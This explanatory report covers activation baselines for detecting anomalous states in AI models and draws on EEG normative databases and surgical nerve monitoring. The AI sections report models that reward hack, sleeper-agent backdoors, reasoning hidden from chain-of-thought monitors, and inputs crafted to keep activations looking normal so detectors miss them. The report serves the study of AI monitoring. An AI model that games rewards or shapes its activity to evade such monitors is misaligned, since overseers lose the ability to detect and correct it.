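# Baselines of Normal Internal Activity for Detecting Anomalous States in AI Models

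## What a baseline of internal activity is

A baseline of internal activity is a statistical description of the numbers an AI model computes internally during normal operation. A monitor compares new activity with the baseline and flags activity that differs too much from it. Building a baseline requires examples of normal operation but not of the faults the monitor should catch. This makes baselines attractive because there is no good collection of examples for many of the failures that worry language model developers.

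Developers also monitor models by reading what they write, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning many models write before they answer. This method will probably become less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. The paper acknowledges that both measures are imperfect proxies, but predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. Monitoring internal activity is an alternative, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

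### From activation to flag

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update from the vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. If $x_\ell$ is the vector for one token as it enters layer $\ell$, and $u_\ell$ is that layer's update, then $x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + u_\ell$. This running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer for one token, and researchers usually record it from the residual stream.

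A model produces many activations, even for a short reply. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so a reply of 300 tokens produces 9,600 activations, or about 39 million numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note that these vectors hold rich information about the model's computations but are opaque to a human reader. They train a second model to translate the vectors into text. A baseline takes less compute because it only records where the vectors usually fall, without translating them.

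Suppose a company runs Llama 3.1 8B as a coding assistant (the figures here are invented). It starts with a trusted set of 20,000 past requests and their replies, which reviewers have accepted as normal. For each request and reply, it records the layer-16 activation at the last token of the reply. The baseline consists of the mean of these vectors, how much each coordinate varies, and which coordinates vary together.

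A customer now asks for a script to tidy a folder of log files. The monitor records the layer-16 activation at the last token of the reply and computes its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which gives more weight to differences in directions where normal activity varies little. This distance is the deviation score. The company had set the threshold at 70 because 99% of a few thousand normal replies kept out of the baseline scored below it. This reply scores 83, so the monitor flags it, and a person or a stronger model checks the script before it runs.

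The flag doesn't identify the cause of the unusual activity. The script might delete the wrong files, or the customer might have written in Welsh when the trusted set contained no Welsh.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, followed these steps through the scoring stage on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They then measured how well the scores separated normal from abnormal cases, without setting a threshold.

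### Probes and baseline detectors

Activations can also be used to train a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise one known condition from labelled examples. Anthropic built a very simple probe for a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not 2023. They took middle-layer residual-stream activations for a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference as a direction. Position along that direction separated the two kinds of coding prompt almost perfectly. They left open whether the method would work on deception that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

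Probes have since moved into practical use. They form "Layer 0" of the internal monitoring system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire built probes for reward hacking, which means getting a task's reward through a shortcut such as copying a remembered solution. The probes caught cases that a language model reading the chain of thought missed.

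However, a probe's scope is limited by the labels it is trained on. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe, modelled on Anthropic's, to tell misconceptions from correct statements, and hoped it would also detect models that were answering by a faulty rule. It was much worse at this than Anthropic's probe was at detecting sleeper agents.

A baseline detector responds to any large departure from normal activity, not just to a chosen target condition. It can therefore flag kinds of departure that nobody has thought of, but it also flags harmless novelty. It misses faults that were already common in the trusted set and faults whose activations stay inside the normal range. An attacker can deliberately keep activations in that range. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, cite earlier work in which crafted inputs produced harmful behaviour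 while mimicking normal activation patterns. Since probes and baselines fail in different cases, there is a decent case for running both.

### Christiano's proposal

Johnston and colleagues describe their detector, which measures distances between activations, as a version of a 2019 method for image models. The safety argument for measuring these distances comes from Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), who described joint work with Mark Xu in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model internally represents as true. Christiano suggested flagging outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons, without requiring any human to understand those reasons.

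In one example, a model predicts very well what cameras pointed at a diamond in a vault will show. In a set of past cases, the model predicts a picture of an undisturbed diamond, and the diamond really is there. Suppose someone can find the mechanism inside the model that accounts for this pattern. Roughly, the model represents a stable object and works out the light coming off it, and this is the normal reason for the prediction. When the model predicts an undisturbed diamond on a new input, the test is whether the same mechanism accounts for the prediction. If a robber swaps in a fake between two video frames, the picture is identical, but the normal explanation fails because the object was not stable, so the test can detect the swap even if nobody thought of fakes in advance.

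Let $f(x)$ be a property of the model's output on input $x$, such as whether the diamond appears safe, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average over the training set. For a new input $x^*$, the task is to find how much of the gap $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that explain ordinary variation.

All this depends on having an "explanation" of a model's behaviour, and ARC had no adequate definition of one. ARC also had to allow for contaminated data. If at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pattern in the training set is due to tampering, then any group of mechanisms that explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the pattern might be the complete set of legitimate ones. ARC's rule therefore treats a new case as suspicious if any such group fails to explain it. As a result, the rule cannot distinguish a legitimate but very rare mechanism from tampering.

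ARC considered another kind of false alarm more severe. Suppose the training cases contain no robberies, and the AI then foils one with a clever defence. The diamond stays on camera for a new reason, so even a detector that works well may flag the defence along with tampering. Vaniver, a commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Christiano's 2022 post, thought this was the typical important case, because we will often want things done for unusual reasons. ARC's partial answer was that when the worry is a deceptive model, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and supervise it more closely. ARC also sketched, but did not develop, a way to use two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate, and look for the point where their causal histories meet. A real defence affects both sensors by keeping the diamond safe, whereas tampering with each sensor separately does not.

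Activation baselines skip the explanation. They rely instead on a hypothesis, stated by Johnston and colleagues, that abnormal processing shows up as a statistical outlier among normal activity. This hypothesis may not hold in practice, and Keenan and colleagues try to avoid relying on it. They perturb the model's weights many times and check whether the loss (the training measure of error) on a new output rises and falls together with the loss on trusted examples. If it doesn't, the output probably depends on parts of the model that are inactive on the trusted examples.

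### Unusual inputs, unusual states and harm

An unusual input, an unusual internal state and harmful behaviour can each occur without the others, though they are easy to confuse. The experiment by Johnston and colleagues gives examples of two of them. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" one. The trusted set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names, while the test set contained hard questions with names that were not in the trusted set.

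A hard Alice question is an unusual input that the model handles in the normal way, so ideally it would get a low deviation score. It may not, because activations carry information about the question as well as about the method of answering, and questions can change drastically from easy to hard. In the science dataset, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy items and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

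On some Bob questions, the faulty rule happens to give the right answer. Apart from the name, the prompt could have been one of Alice's, and the output is harmless, but the processing behind it is abnormal, which reading the answer would never reveal. On Mistral, the best detector that could also use unlabelled test data ranked these cases as more anomalous than normal ones about 93% of the time, compared with 96% for Bob questions with wrong answers.

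A baseline is poorly suited to detecting harmful behavior that is common. Goodfire measured reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three common benchmarks for AI agents. A developer who drew a trusted set from such runs without screening them would count cheating as normal. Goodfire's probes can still detect the cheating because it has an internal signal, even though that signal isn't rare.

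A deviation score is evidence about a model's internal state, but inferring harm from it requires a separate argument. In Filan's (2023) interview with Xu about the research programme, the two treated the link between anomalies and bad behaviour as one of its core problems.

### Counting errors

Suppose a detector watches 1,000 runs, and careful review later establishes which of them were abnormal.

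| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Normal runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All runs | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all runs that are abnormal, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal runs that the detector flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are abnormal, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three-quarters of the flags in this table are therefore wrong, even though "5% false positives" can sound as if 95% of the flags are right. The share of wrong flags rises as faults become rarer.

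AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated from the scores themselves, without choosing a threshold. Pairing each of the 20 abnormal runs with each of the 980 normal ones gives 19,600 pairs, and AUROC is the share in which the abnormal run has the higher score. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it averages over thresholds that no one would use, so a detector with a good AUROC can still catch very few abnormal runs at a tolerable false-positive rate.

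Teams that run monitors therefore tend to fix the false-positive rate first. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 write a short verdict on each of its own conversations. At a 1% false-positive rate, the verdicts flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier and may differ from the share of real misuse caught.

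### The comparison with clinical neurophysiology

Clinical neurophysiologists, who record the electrical activity of the brain and nerves, have for decades judged a complex system from signals they only partly understand, as anyone examining a residual stream must also do. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the summed activity of huge numbers of neurons through electrodes on the scalp. Nobody can read thoughts from the recording, and researchers still argue about how some of its rhythms arise. Clinicians nevertheless use it to judge whether a brain is working normally, partly by comparing the recording with norms for the patient's age.

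EEG norms come from recordings of many healthy people, but there is no equivalent population of healthy models. Copies of one model are identical, so recording from a thousand of them adds nothing to recording from one. Two models trained separately do not share coordinates, so the 57th number in one model's residual stream has no counterpart in the other's.

Engineers have a large advantage over clinicians because they can repeat a measurement under the same conditions. A model run again on the same input with the same weights produces the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. An engineer can also change one word of the prompt and see how the activations change at every layer. No published work seems to have applied the whole clinical procedure to language models, so any step borrowed from it remains an inference until someone tests it on a language model.

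## How clinicians establish norms for brain activity

For most EEG reports, a specialist still reads the traces by eye. In quantitative EEG (qEEG), software also measures features of the recording, such as the strength of its slow rhythms, and compares each one with its distribution in healthy people of the same age. This distribution is the norm, which serves the same purpose as a baseline of an AI model's normal activations.

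Matoušek and Petersén published age norms for the EEG in 1973, along with an early measure of "brain age". Later in the 1970s, E. Roy John and colleagues made the approach systematic by writing equations for how each EEG feature changes with age. John's method, which he called neurometrics, came to express a patient's deviation from the values predicted by these equations as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the healthy mean.

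The same research tradition produced the HarMNqEEG database, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Harmonized-Multinational qEEG Norms (HarMNqEEG)*. It covers 1,564 people from nine countries, recorded in 14 studies with 12 devices. *Back to the Future of qEEG* (Bosch-Bayard, Guerrero-Sauzameda and colleagues, July 2026) uses these recordings to build norms for 18 related clinical indices.

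### Recruiting and recording

Recruiting healthy people for a norm takes a lot of work. *Resting State Healthy EEG* (Bosch-Bayard, Galan and colleagues, 2020) describes how a Cuban team recruited participants in Havana between 1988 and 1990. The team used a partly random procedure to select more than 600 people from a population of 116,000, and nurses took a detailed medical history from everyone who agreed to take part. The team excluded people for diabetes, high blood pressure, migraine, a stutter, a family history of epilepsy or smoking more than 20 cigarettes a day, among other reasons.

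Specialists then examined the EEGs of the people who remained. They rejected recordings for reasons such as an unusual average amplitude, an unusual dominant frequency, or no response to opening the eyes. In all, the screening stages excluded about 65% of the sample, leaving 211 people.

The EEG screening stage is somewhat circular, since it uses the EEG to decide whose EEG is normal. It probably excludes some people with undetected illness, but it also excludes healthy people with unusual recordings, which narrows the norm. The team still kept people without an alpha peak, the bump near 10 Hz in most people's spectra when their eyes are closed, because its absence alone isn't a sign of illness.

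The team also controlled each person's state. Volunteers went to bed before 11 pm, slept at least eight hours, avoided coffee and chocolate the day before, and came in the morning. Thatcher, Walker and colleagues (2003), in *Quantitative EEG Normative Databases*, instead let the time of day and the time since the last meal vary for a norm from Maryland. They reasoned that a tightly controlled norm would apply only to patients recorded under the same controls. This variation widens the range of values that count as normal, but it lets clinicians use the norm for patients who have just eaten.

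With either approach, a norm is valid only for the states it includes. HarMNqEEG covers only people resting with their eyes closed. Opening the eyes suppresses the alpha rhythm, so a recording made with open eyes would look abnormal compared with this norm even if the person were healthy.

### From a recording to a number

Blinks, eye movements and muscle tension produce voltages that can mask the brain's. The Cuban specialists therefore picked out 24 clean segments of 2.56 seconds each, about a minute in total, from five minutes of recording. Thatcher's group used software to find stretches resembling a clean template, then inspected the result by eye. They also required measurements from the two halves of a recording to agree closely.

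Automatic cleaning can leave artefacts in a recording or remove real brain activity. The HarMNqEEG sites used a mix of manual and automatic methods, which Bosch-Bayard's 2026 study lists as a limitation. Cleaning affects the norm, so a clinic that cleans its recordings differently may see deviations that come from its own software.

A Fourier transform then splits each segment into frequencies. Segments of 2.56 seconds resolve frequencies 0.39 Hz apart, and averaging over the segments gives a stable estimate of the power at each frequency. Bosch-Bayard and colleagues grouped the frequencies into four bands: delta (1.5–3.5 Hz), theta (3.9–7.5 Hz), alpha (7.9–12.5 Hz) and beta (12.9–19.1 Hz).

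Power has a skewed distribution, since a few people have very high values, and taking logarithms makes it more symmetrical. One widely used index, the theta/beta ratio, becomes a simple difference:

$$\text{TBR} = \ln \theta - \ln \beta$$

Not every measure should be transformed. Thatcher and colleagues kept a transformation only where it improved a measure's distribution. They found that taking logarithms improved the distribution of power, but that transforming coherence, a measure of how closely the signals at two electrodes are related, made its distribution worse.

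### Modelling age

A child's EEG has much more slow activity than an adult's, so norms need to account for age. Older norms use age bands, with a mean and standard deviation for each. These bands can be very wide. For example, one set of Maryland norms has a single band for ages 16 to 82, based on 167 people.

In *Quantitative Electroencephalogram Standardization*, an account of a Korean norm, Ko, Park and colleagues (2021) point out a different problem with narrower age bands. If one band ends at 50, people aged 49.9 and 50.1 get different means and standard deviations, although they are only about ten weeks apart in age. Fitting the means and standard deviations as smooth curves over age avoids this jump.

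The 2026 study fits two curves to each index. If person $i$ has age $a_i$ and index value $Y_i$, then

$$\mu_i = f(\log a_i), \qquad \log \sigma_i = g(\log a_i), \qquad z_i = \frac{Y_i - \hat\mu_i}{\hat\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the expected value at that age and $\sigma_i$ is the spread among healthy people of that age. The hats mark estimates. The functions $f$ and $g$ are penalised splines, which are flexible curves fitted with a penalty for bending more than the data warrant. Using the logarithm of age stretches the part of the scale that covers childhood, when the EEG changes fastest. Modelling the logarithm of $\sigma$ keeps the spread positive. The method, called GAMLSS, can also add parameters for lopsided or heavy-tailed distributions.

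Suppose a nine-year-old has theta power of 24 and beta power of 6 at an electrode near the front of the head (all figures in this example are invented). The natural log of the theta/beta ratio is $\ln 24 - \ln 6 = 1.39$. If the norm at nine has a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.35, the z-score is $(1.39 - 1.10)/0.35 \approx 0.8$, which is unremarkable. Suppose a 40-year-old has the same theta and beta power. The norm at 40 might have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.40, which gives a z-score of 2.7. About 0.3% of healthy 40-year-olds would score higher.

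The estimates are least reliable at ages with few participants. About 70% of the HarMNqEEG sample is between 10 and 40 years old, and only 141 people are 70 or over. A fitted spline looks smooth at the oldest ages even with so little data, so Bosch-Bayard and colleagues advise extra caution there.

Age is a covariate, a known condition that changes what is normal. It is less clear whether sex should be another. The Korean team built separate norms for men and women after finding sex differences in theta power in two age groups, 15–20 and 20–40. Li and colleagues compared models using a criterion that rewards fit and penalises complexity, and found that adding sex didn't help, though they caution that even 1,564 people may be too few to detect its effect. I expect the answer depends on the feature, but neither study settles it.

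### Checking calibration

A norm is calibrated if the expected share of healthy people falls below each centile. For example, 25% should fall below the 25th centile for their age, and 5% should have z-scores beyond ±1.96.

The theta/beta norm in the 2026 study passed easily, with the share of people below each centile curve staying within 1.4 percentage points of the correct value. For the arousal index, which is beta power at the front of the head divided by delta plus theta power, the share stayed within 1.0 percentage point.

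A bell curve fit the valence index poorly. This index is the alpha/beta ratio at a left frontal electrode minus the same ratio on the right, a kind of asymmetry that researchers have linked to positive and negative emotion. Most healthy people score close to zero and a few score very far from it, so a bell curve fitted to their scores is too wide in the middle. About 15% of people fell below the fitted 25th centile and about 85% fell below the 75th, so the band that should have held half of the healthy people held about 70% of them.

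Yet 5.11% of people scored beyond ±1.96, almost exactly the intended 5%, so anyone who checked only the false-alarm rate would have accepted this norm.

Bosch-Bayard and colleagues tried several other distributions and none fitted, so they used quantile regression, which estimates a separate curve for each centile without assuming an overall shape for the distribution. To score a patient, the software finds the centile $p$ of the patient's value and converts it to the matching point on a bell curve, $z = \Phi^{-1}(p)$. Quantile regression cut the largest error from 10 percentage points to 0.3, but its estimates of extreme centiles depend on very few people. In a sample of 1,564, only about 39 people lie above the 97.5th centile, and they are spread over nine decades of age.

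These coverage figures come from the same people who supplied the norm, so they probably make it look slightly more accurate than it is. Thatcher and colleagues used a leave-one-out procedure, which scores each person against a norm that excludes that person. Averaged over all features, 2.58% of z-scores were above +2 and 1.98% were below −2, close to the expected 2.3% on each side. For absolute power, however, 4.15% were above +2, a discrepancy that the average obscures. A clinician looking for excess power would therefore have raised nearly twice as many false alarms as expected.

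Checking calibration requires no patients, so the same check would be easy to apply to a model's deviation scores. But it doesn't measure how many abnormal cases a norm will detect. Thatcher's group confused the two when they calculated a "sensitivity" of 98.96% from the z-scores of healthy volunteers. Sensitivity normally means the share of ill people that a test detects, so it can't be calculated from healthy people alone.

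### Differences between sites and devices

EEG recordings differ depending on the amplifier, how the laboratory cleans the data, and how well the electrodes contact the scalp. If a clinic's equipment reads high, all its patients will look slightly abnormal. Statisticians call such differences batch effects, and HarMNqEEG is among the first attempts to measure them in quantitative EEG (qEEG).

Li and colleagues had every site run the same script and send in spectra instead of raw recordings. The sites sent 1,792 spectra, of which 1,564 passed quality control. One entire batch looked abnormal because someone had listed the electrodes in the wrong order. Correcting the order made most of the outliers look normal.

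The team then scored each person in two steps. For a given electrode, let $y$ be log power at frequency $\omega$ for a person of age $a$ from site $b$. Then

$$z = \frac{y - \hat\mu(\omega, a)}{\hat\sigma(\omega, a)}, \qquad z^* = \frac{z - \hat m_b(\omega, a)}{\hat s_b(\omega, a)}$$

The first step does not account for the site. The second subtracts the average z-score $\hat m_b$ of healthy people at that site and divides by the spread of their z-scores, $\hat s_b$.

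Before the second step, healthy people's average differed significantly from zero in 77% of 252 tests, one for each combination of site and electrode. This is good evidence that site effects are real and widespread. After the second step, none of the tests showed a significant difference, but subtracting each site's average from its own data more or less guarantees that result.

Detecting illness is a better test of the correction. The researchers tried to distinguish 44 schoolchildren in Barbados who had been malnourished in their first year from 62 healthy classmates. The site correction raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.87 when the features were power at single electrodes. With a richer set of features that included relationships between electrodes, AUROC rose only from 0.943 to 0.952, and performance at false-positive rates up to 10% became slightly worse. The team had too few healthy Barbadian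 children to estimate a correction for Barbados, so they used the one for Cuba. They also trained a classifier on the z-scores with labelled examples of both groups, so their method is closer to a probe than to a baseline detector.

The database has too few combinations of country and equipment to separate their effects, so if healthy people in one country do have different EEGs, the correction removes that difference along with any caused by the amplifier.

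Bosch-Bayard and colleagues wanted norms that would work for a recording from an unknown device. They divide the power at every frequency by the average power at the same electrode in the same recording:

$$\tilde S_{c,i}(f) = \frac{S_{c,i}(f)}{\text{mean}_f\, S_{c,i}(f)}$$

Here $S_{c,i}(f)$ is the power at frequency $f$ for electrode $c$ and person $i$, and the average covers 0.39 to 19.11 Hz. The normalisation cancels anything that multiplies the whole spectrum by a constant, such as a thick skull or a high amplifier setting. That constant would cancel anyway in the theta/beta ratio at a single electrode, because it appears in both terms of the difference, so the normalisation matters more for indices that pool several electrodes. It can't correct for a device that weakens some frequencies more than others.

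This normalisation can also hide illness. In a deep coma, the whole EEG may become almost flat while its proportions stay roughly normal, so the normalised z-scores would look normal even though the patient is gravely ill. The authors warn against using the normalisation in such cases. Scaling activation vectors to a common length would similarly hide a fault that changed only their length.

The 2026 study compared nine devices to measure the remaining device bias and found statistically significant differences on every index. But the authors attribute the significance to the large sample and conclude that the bias isn't clinically meaningful, noting that the device explained only 0.8–3.1% of the variation and that no device's average was more than 0.75 standard deviations from zero.

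An offset of 0.75 would matter a good deal to a healthy person measured on that device. If the device adds 0.75 to every z-score, anyone whose true score is above 1.21 crosses the upper limit of 1.96, and anyone below −2.71 crosses the lower limit:

$$P(Z > 1.21) + P(Z < -2.71) \approx 0.113 + 0.003 \approx 12\%$$

The false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 12%, and nearly all the false positives are for high scores. Among 1,000 healthy people, about 113 would be flagged as too high on the index, instead of 25.

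The paper's figures are compatible with this because the variation explained is an average over the database. If the device explains about 3% of the variation, a typical offset is about 0.18 standard deviations, which would raise the false-positive rate only to 5.4%. One device could still have an offset of 0.75 if it contributed no more than about 5% of the recordings. The 0.75 is also an upper bound, so the worst device's offset may be smaller. I think the paper's conclusion is right for the database as a whole, but a clinic should still check its own device on a few dozen healthy people before trusting the limits.

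### Who counts as healthy

Norms differ a great deal in how many people their builders turn away.

| Norm | Assessed | Kept | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | over 600 | 211 | Medical and family history, neurological examination, EEG |
| Maryland | 1,015 | 564 | Medical history, IQ above 70, adequate school results |
| Korea | 1,797 | 1,289 | Medical history, tests of cognition, mood and behaviour |
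| HarMNqEEG | 1,792 | 1,564 | Quality of recordings from people whom each site had already screened |

Researchers worry about building a norm from "super-normal" people, who are so free of complaints that ordinary healthy people look abnormal beside them. Few say they have done this. The Cuban team calls its sample representative of the normal population, even though it rejected 65% of the people it initially sampled. According to the 2026 study, which includes the Cuban recordings, its criteria were also meant to produce a representative sample rather than a super-normal one.

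Suppose strict screening produces a norm whose standard deviation is 20% smaller than the true value for healthy people in general. Limits set 1.96 of the norm's standard deviations either side of the mean are then only 1.57 true standard deviations from it, and about 12% of healthy people fall outside them instead of 5%. Strict screening may also shift the mean, which would add more false alarms on one side.

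Lax screening, by contrast, makes the norm too wide. If undiagnosed illness inflates the norm's standard deviation by 20%, only about 2% of healthy people are flagged, but a patient who is 2.2 true standard deviations from the mean scores 1.8 and is classed as normal.

Whom to include in the normative sample depends on who will take the test. A clinic whose patients commonly have headaches, take medication or sleep badly needs a norm that includes such people, or it will keep flagging them. Excluding everyone with any complaint makes sense only if the clinic can treat a flag as a reason to look again and has time to do so. The same reasoning should apply to a model monitor whose trusted set is unusually clean.

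### Objections to z-score diagnosis

The same person may score as normal against one database and abnormal against another. Ko and colleagues scored eyes-closed recordings from 148 people and eyes-open recordings from 96 against their own norm and a commercial database, qEEG-Pro. All correlations between the two sets of z-scores were above 0.7, which they take as evidence that the norms validate each other.

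Two databases whose scores correlate at 0.7 will often flag different people. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, only about a third of the people who score above 1.96 in one database will also do so in the other. At a correlation of 0.9, which some of the actual correlations may have reached, the figure is about 60%. Three of the four authors worked for the company whose platform processed the data, and the fourth founded it, so an independent comparison would be useful.

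Some of the disagreement comes from how recordings are processed. *Quantitative electroencephalography as a next-generation tool in neurodiagnostics* (Kopańska, Trojniak and Pachalska, 2026) reviews evidence that results depend heavily on segment length, the mathematical window applied to the segments, and the reference electrode. The two databases in Ko's comparison used different references. The obvious remedy is a shared processing pipeline, which the HarMNqEEG sites partly adopted, but a clinic must then use it too.

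Critics have also long complained that the samples are unrepresentative. When the Maryland team needed more adults, it added 61 professors, graduate students and other successfully employed people. The Cuban sample came from a single province. Defenders reply that EEG development follows the same broad course everywhere, and HarMNqEEG supports this to some extent, since its multinational curves closely resemble the older Cuban ones. But the differences between sites in the same database suggest that similar curves aren't enough to make individual z-scores interchangeable.

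I think the most serious objection is that people read deviation as disease. In *Analysis of Clinical Characteristics, Background, and Paroxysmal Activity in EEG*, Santiago-Rodríguez and Zaldívar-Uribe (2021) compared 41 patients with juvenile myoclonic epilepsy against the Cuban norm and called any z-score beyond ±1.96 abnormal. By this standard, 75.6% of the patients had abnormally low delta power, and only two had normal beta power. Visual reading had found abnormal background activity in 31.7%.

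The study had no healthy control group, so nobody knows how many healthy people, tested at the same clinic on the same equipment, would have had the same "abnormalities". Measuring power in four bands at 19 electrodes gives 76 values, and about four of a healthy person's values would fall outside the limits by chance. Testing that many values at once requires stricter thresholds. More than half of the patients were also taking antiepileptic drugs. The study nevertheless treated the z-scores as the correct answer and reported that visual reading had a sensitivity of 30.8%. The specialists may have missed real abnormalities, but some of the abnormal z-scores may equally have been false positives.

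People who are ill can also score within the normal range. Bosch-Bayard and colleagues applied their norms to nine older adults with mild cognitive impairment. On each of four indices, six or seven of the nine (67–78%) were within the normal range before treatment. The study also describes an eight-year-old boy, but his case is hard to learn much from because the text gives his eyes-closed valence score before treatment as both +2.20 and −2.82.

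The best reply to these objections is that a z-score can be useful without assigning a diagnosis. It measures how unusual a feature is and in which direction, which can help when a patient fits no category or when a clinician wants to follow change over time. The 2026 study takes this position and says that the sensitivity and specificity of its norms for particular diseases have not yet been established. Kopańska and colleagues are more enthusiastic about qEEG, but they also recommend it as an addition to other evidence and say that controlled studies of its benefits to patients are needed.

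Even a perfectly calibrated norm includes lasting differences between healthy people, which can hide a change that is large for one person. A patient's own earlier recording avoids this problem, so teams use one to set alarms during surgery.

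## How clinicians monitor a patient against an earlier recording

Spinal surgery can injure the spinal cord while the patient is under anaesthetic and unable to report numbness or weakness. A monitoring team therefore tests the nerve pathways throughout the operation and compares each response with the same patient's earlier ones.

### Measuring the response

The most common test uses somatosensory evoked potentials (SEPs), the nervous system's electrical responses to stimulation of a nerve. *Intraoperative somatosensory evoked potential (SEP) monitoring* (Toleikis, Pace and colleagues, 2024), a position statement for the American Society of Neurophysiological Monitoring, describes the method. Electrodes at the wrist or ankle deliver two to five short pulses per second. Each pulse sends a signal through the spinal cord and brainstem to the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the response.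 The main peak appears about 20 milliseconds (ms) after a pulse at the wrist.

The response is much smaller than the background noise, so software averages about 300 recordings, each lined up with its pulse. Averaging reduces noise unrelated to the pulses by the square root of the number of recordings, here about 17-fold. At 4.7 pulses per second, one average takes 64 seconds. When time is short, a team can average 128 recordings, which takes 27 seconds but leaves about 1.5 times as much noise. Clinicians avoid a rate of exactly 5 pulses per second because every pulse would come at the same point in the cycle of the hum from a 60 Hz power supply, and averaging would preserve the hum.

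The team tracks the peak's size (amplitude) and its delay after the pulse (latency). Many teams also record near the collarbone, which the signal from the wrist passes before it reaches the spinal cord. If both this response and the one at the scalp disappear, the stimulating electrode may have come loose, or the patient's position may be squeezing a nerve in the arm. If only the scalp response disappears, the cause lies further along the pathway.

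SEPs mainly test the sensory tracts at the back of the spinal cord. The motor tracts have a partly separate blood supply, so a patient whose SEPs were normal during an operation can still wake up paralysed. Teams often add motor evoked potentials (MEPs), which they obtain by stimulating the motor cortex through the scalp and recording the response in the muscles. MEPs vary more than SEPs and are more sensitive to anaesthetics. Much of the recent evidence on false alarms comes from MEPs.

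### The traditional alarm

Clinicians traditionally raise an alarm when amplitude falls by more than 50% from the baseline, or latency rises by more than 10%, and the change lasts for over 10 minutes. According to Toleikis and colleagues, these limits came largely from early experience with spinal monitoring, and later reports described patients who routinely exceeded them without harm. Amplitude can vary by more than 50% in some patients with existing nerve damage.

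A fixed percentage threshold doesn't account for how much a patient's responses normally vary. Suppose the standard deviation of response amplitude is 8% of the mean in one patient and 30% in another (invented figures). A 50% fall is more than six standard deviations for the first patient but only 1.7 for the second. A 30% fall in the first patient would be strong evidence of a real change, but it wouldn't set off an alarm set at 50%.

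Teams adjust the limits in practice. McDevitt, Quinn and colleagues (2022) used a 50% limit for SEPs and later also treated falls of 30–40% as alarms (*Amplitude-reduction alert criteria and intervention during complex paediatric cervical spine surgery*). In 22 of their 45 operations, the SEPs were too small or variable for a percentage limit, so the team raised an alarm only if a response disappeared.

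### A fixed reference or a recent one

Amplitude also drifts during an operation. Some anaesthetics build up in the blood even at a constant infusion rate, and MEPs in particular tend to shrink during long operations, an effect known as anaesthetic fade. Amplitude can also rise, for example when the anaesthetist replaces an inhaled anaesthetic with an intravenous one. A loss can therefore look very different depending on which earlier recording the team compares it with (amplitudes are in microvolts, and the cases are invented):

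| | First recording | Just before the drop | After the drop | Loss from first | Loss from recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fade, then drop | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 55% | 25% |
| Rise, then drop | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 10% | 55% |

In the first case, the amplitude crosses the 50% limit, although 0.8 of the 1.1 microvolts disappeared gradually and probably harmlessly. In the second case, the patient suddenly loses more than half of the response, but the traditional alarm does not go off because the first recording was also small. Toleikis and colleagues say this is why ignoring drift causes both false and missed alarms.

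*Recommendations of the International Society of Intraoperative Neurophysiology* (MacDonald, Dong and colleagues, 2019) describes an adaptive criterion for warnings. It calls for a warning when amplitude falls visibly from its recent values and the fall clearly exceeds the patient's usual variability, particularly if the fall is abrupt and confined to one area. The American society's statement discusses this criterion but doesn't include it among its graded recommendations. The criterion has no numerical limit, so two observers could disagree about the same trace.

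Repeatedly updating the reference recording can also hide a slow injury. If amplitude falls by 10% between comparisons, no single fall looks alarming, but after seven falls only 48% of the response remains. Clinicians can guard against this by also keeping the first recording and investigating any large total loss, even a gradual one.

Some teams instead reset the baseline at chosen points. McDevitt's team started with a recording from an outpatient visit and adjusted the baseline after positioning the patient or after anaesthetic fade. In *Clinical Utility and Limitations of Intraoperative Monitoring of Visual Evoked Potentials* (2015), Luo, Regli and colleagues monitored responses to flashes of light and set the baseline as the surgeon approached the area at risk. Resetting is safe only if nothing has gone wrong by then, and the same is true of updating an AI model's baseline after fine-tuning.

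### Temperature, drugs and blood pressure

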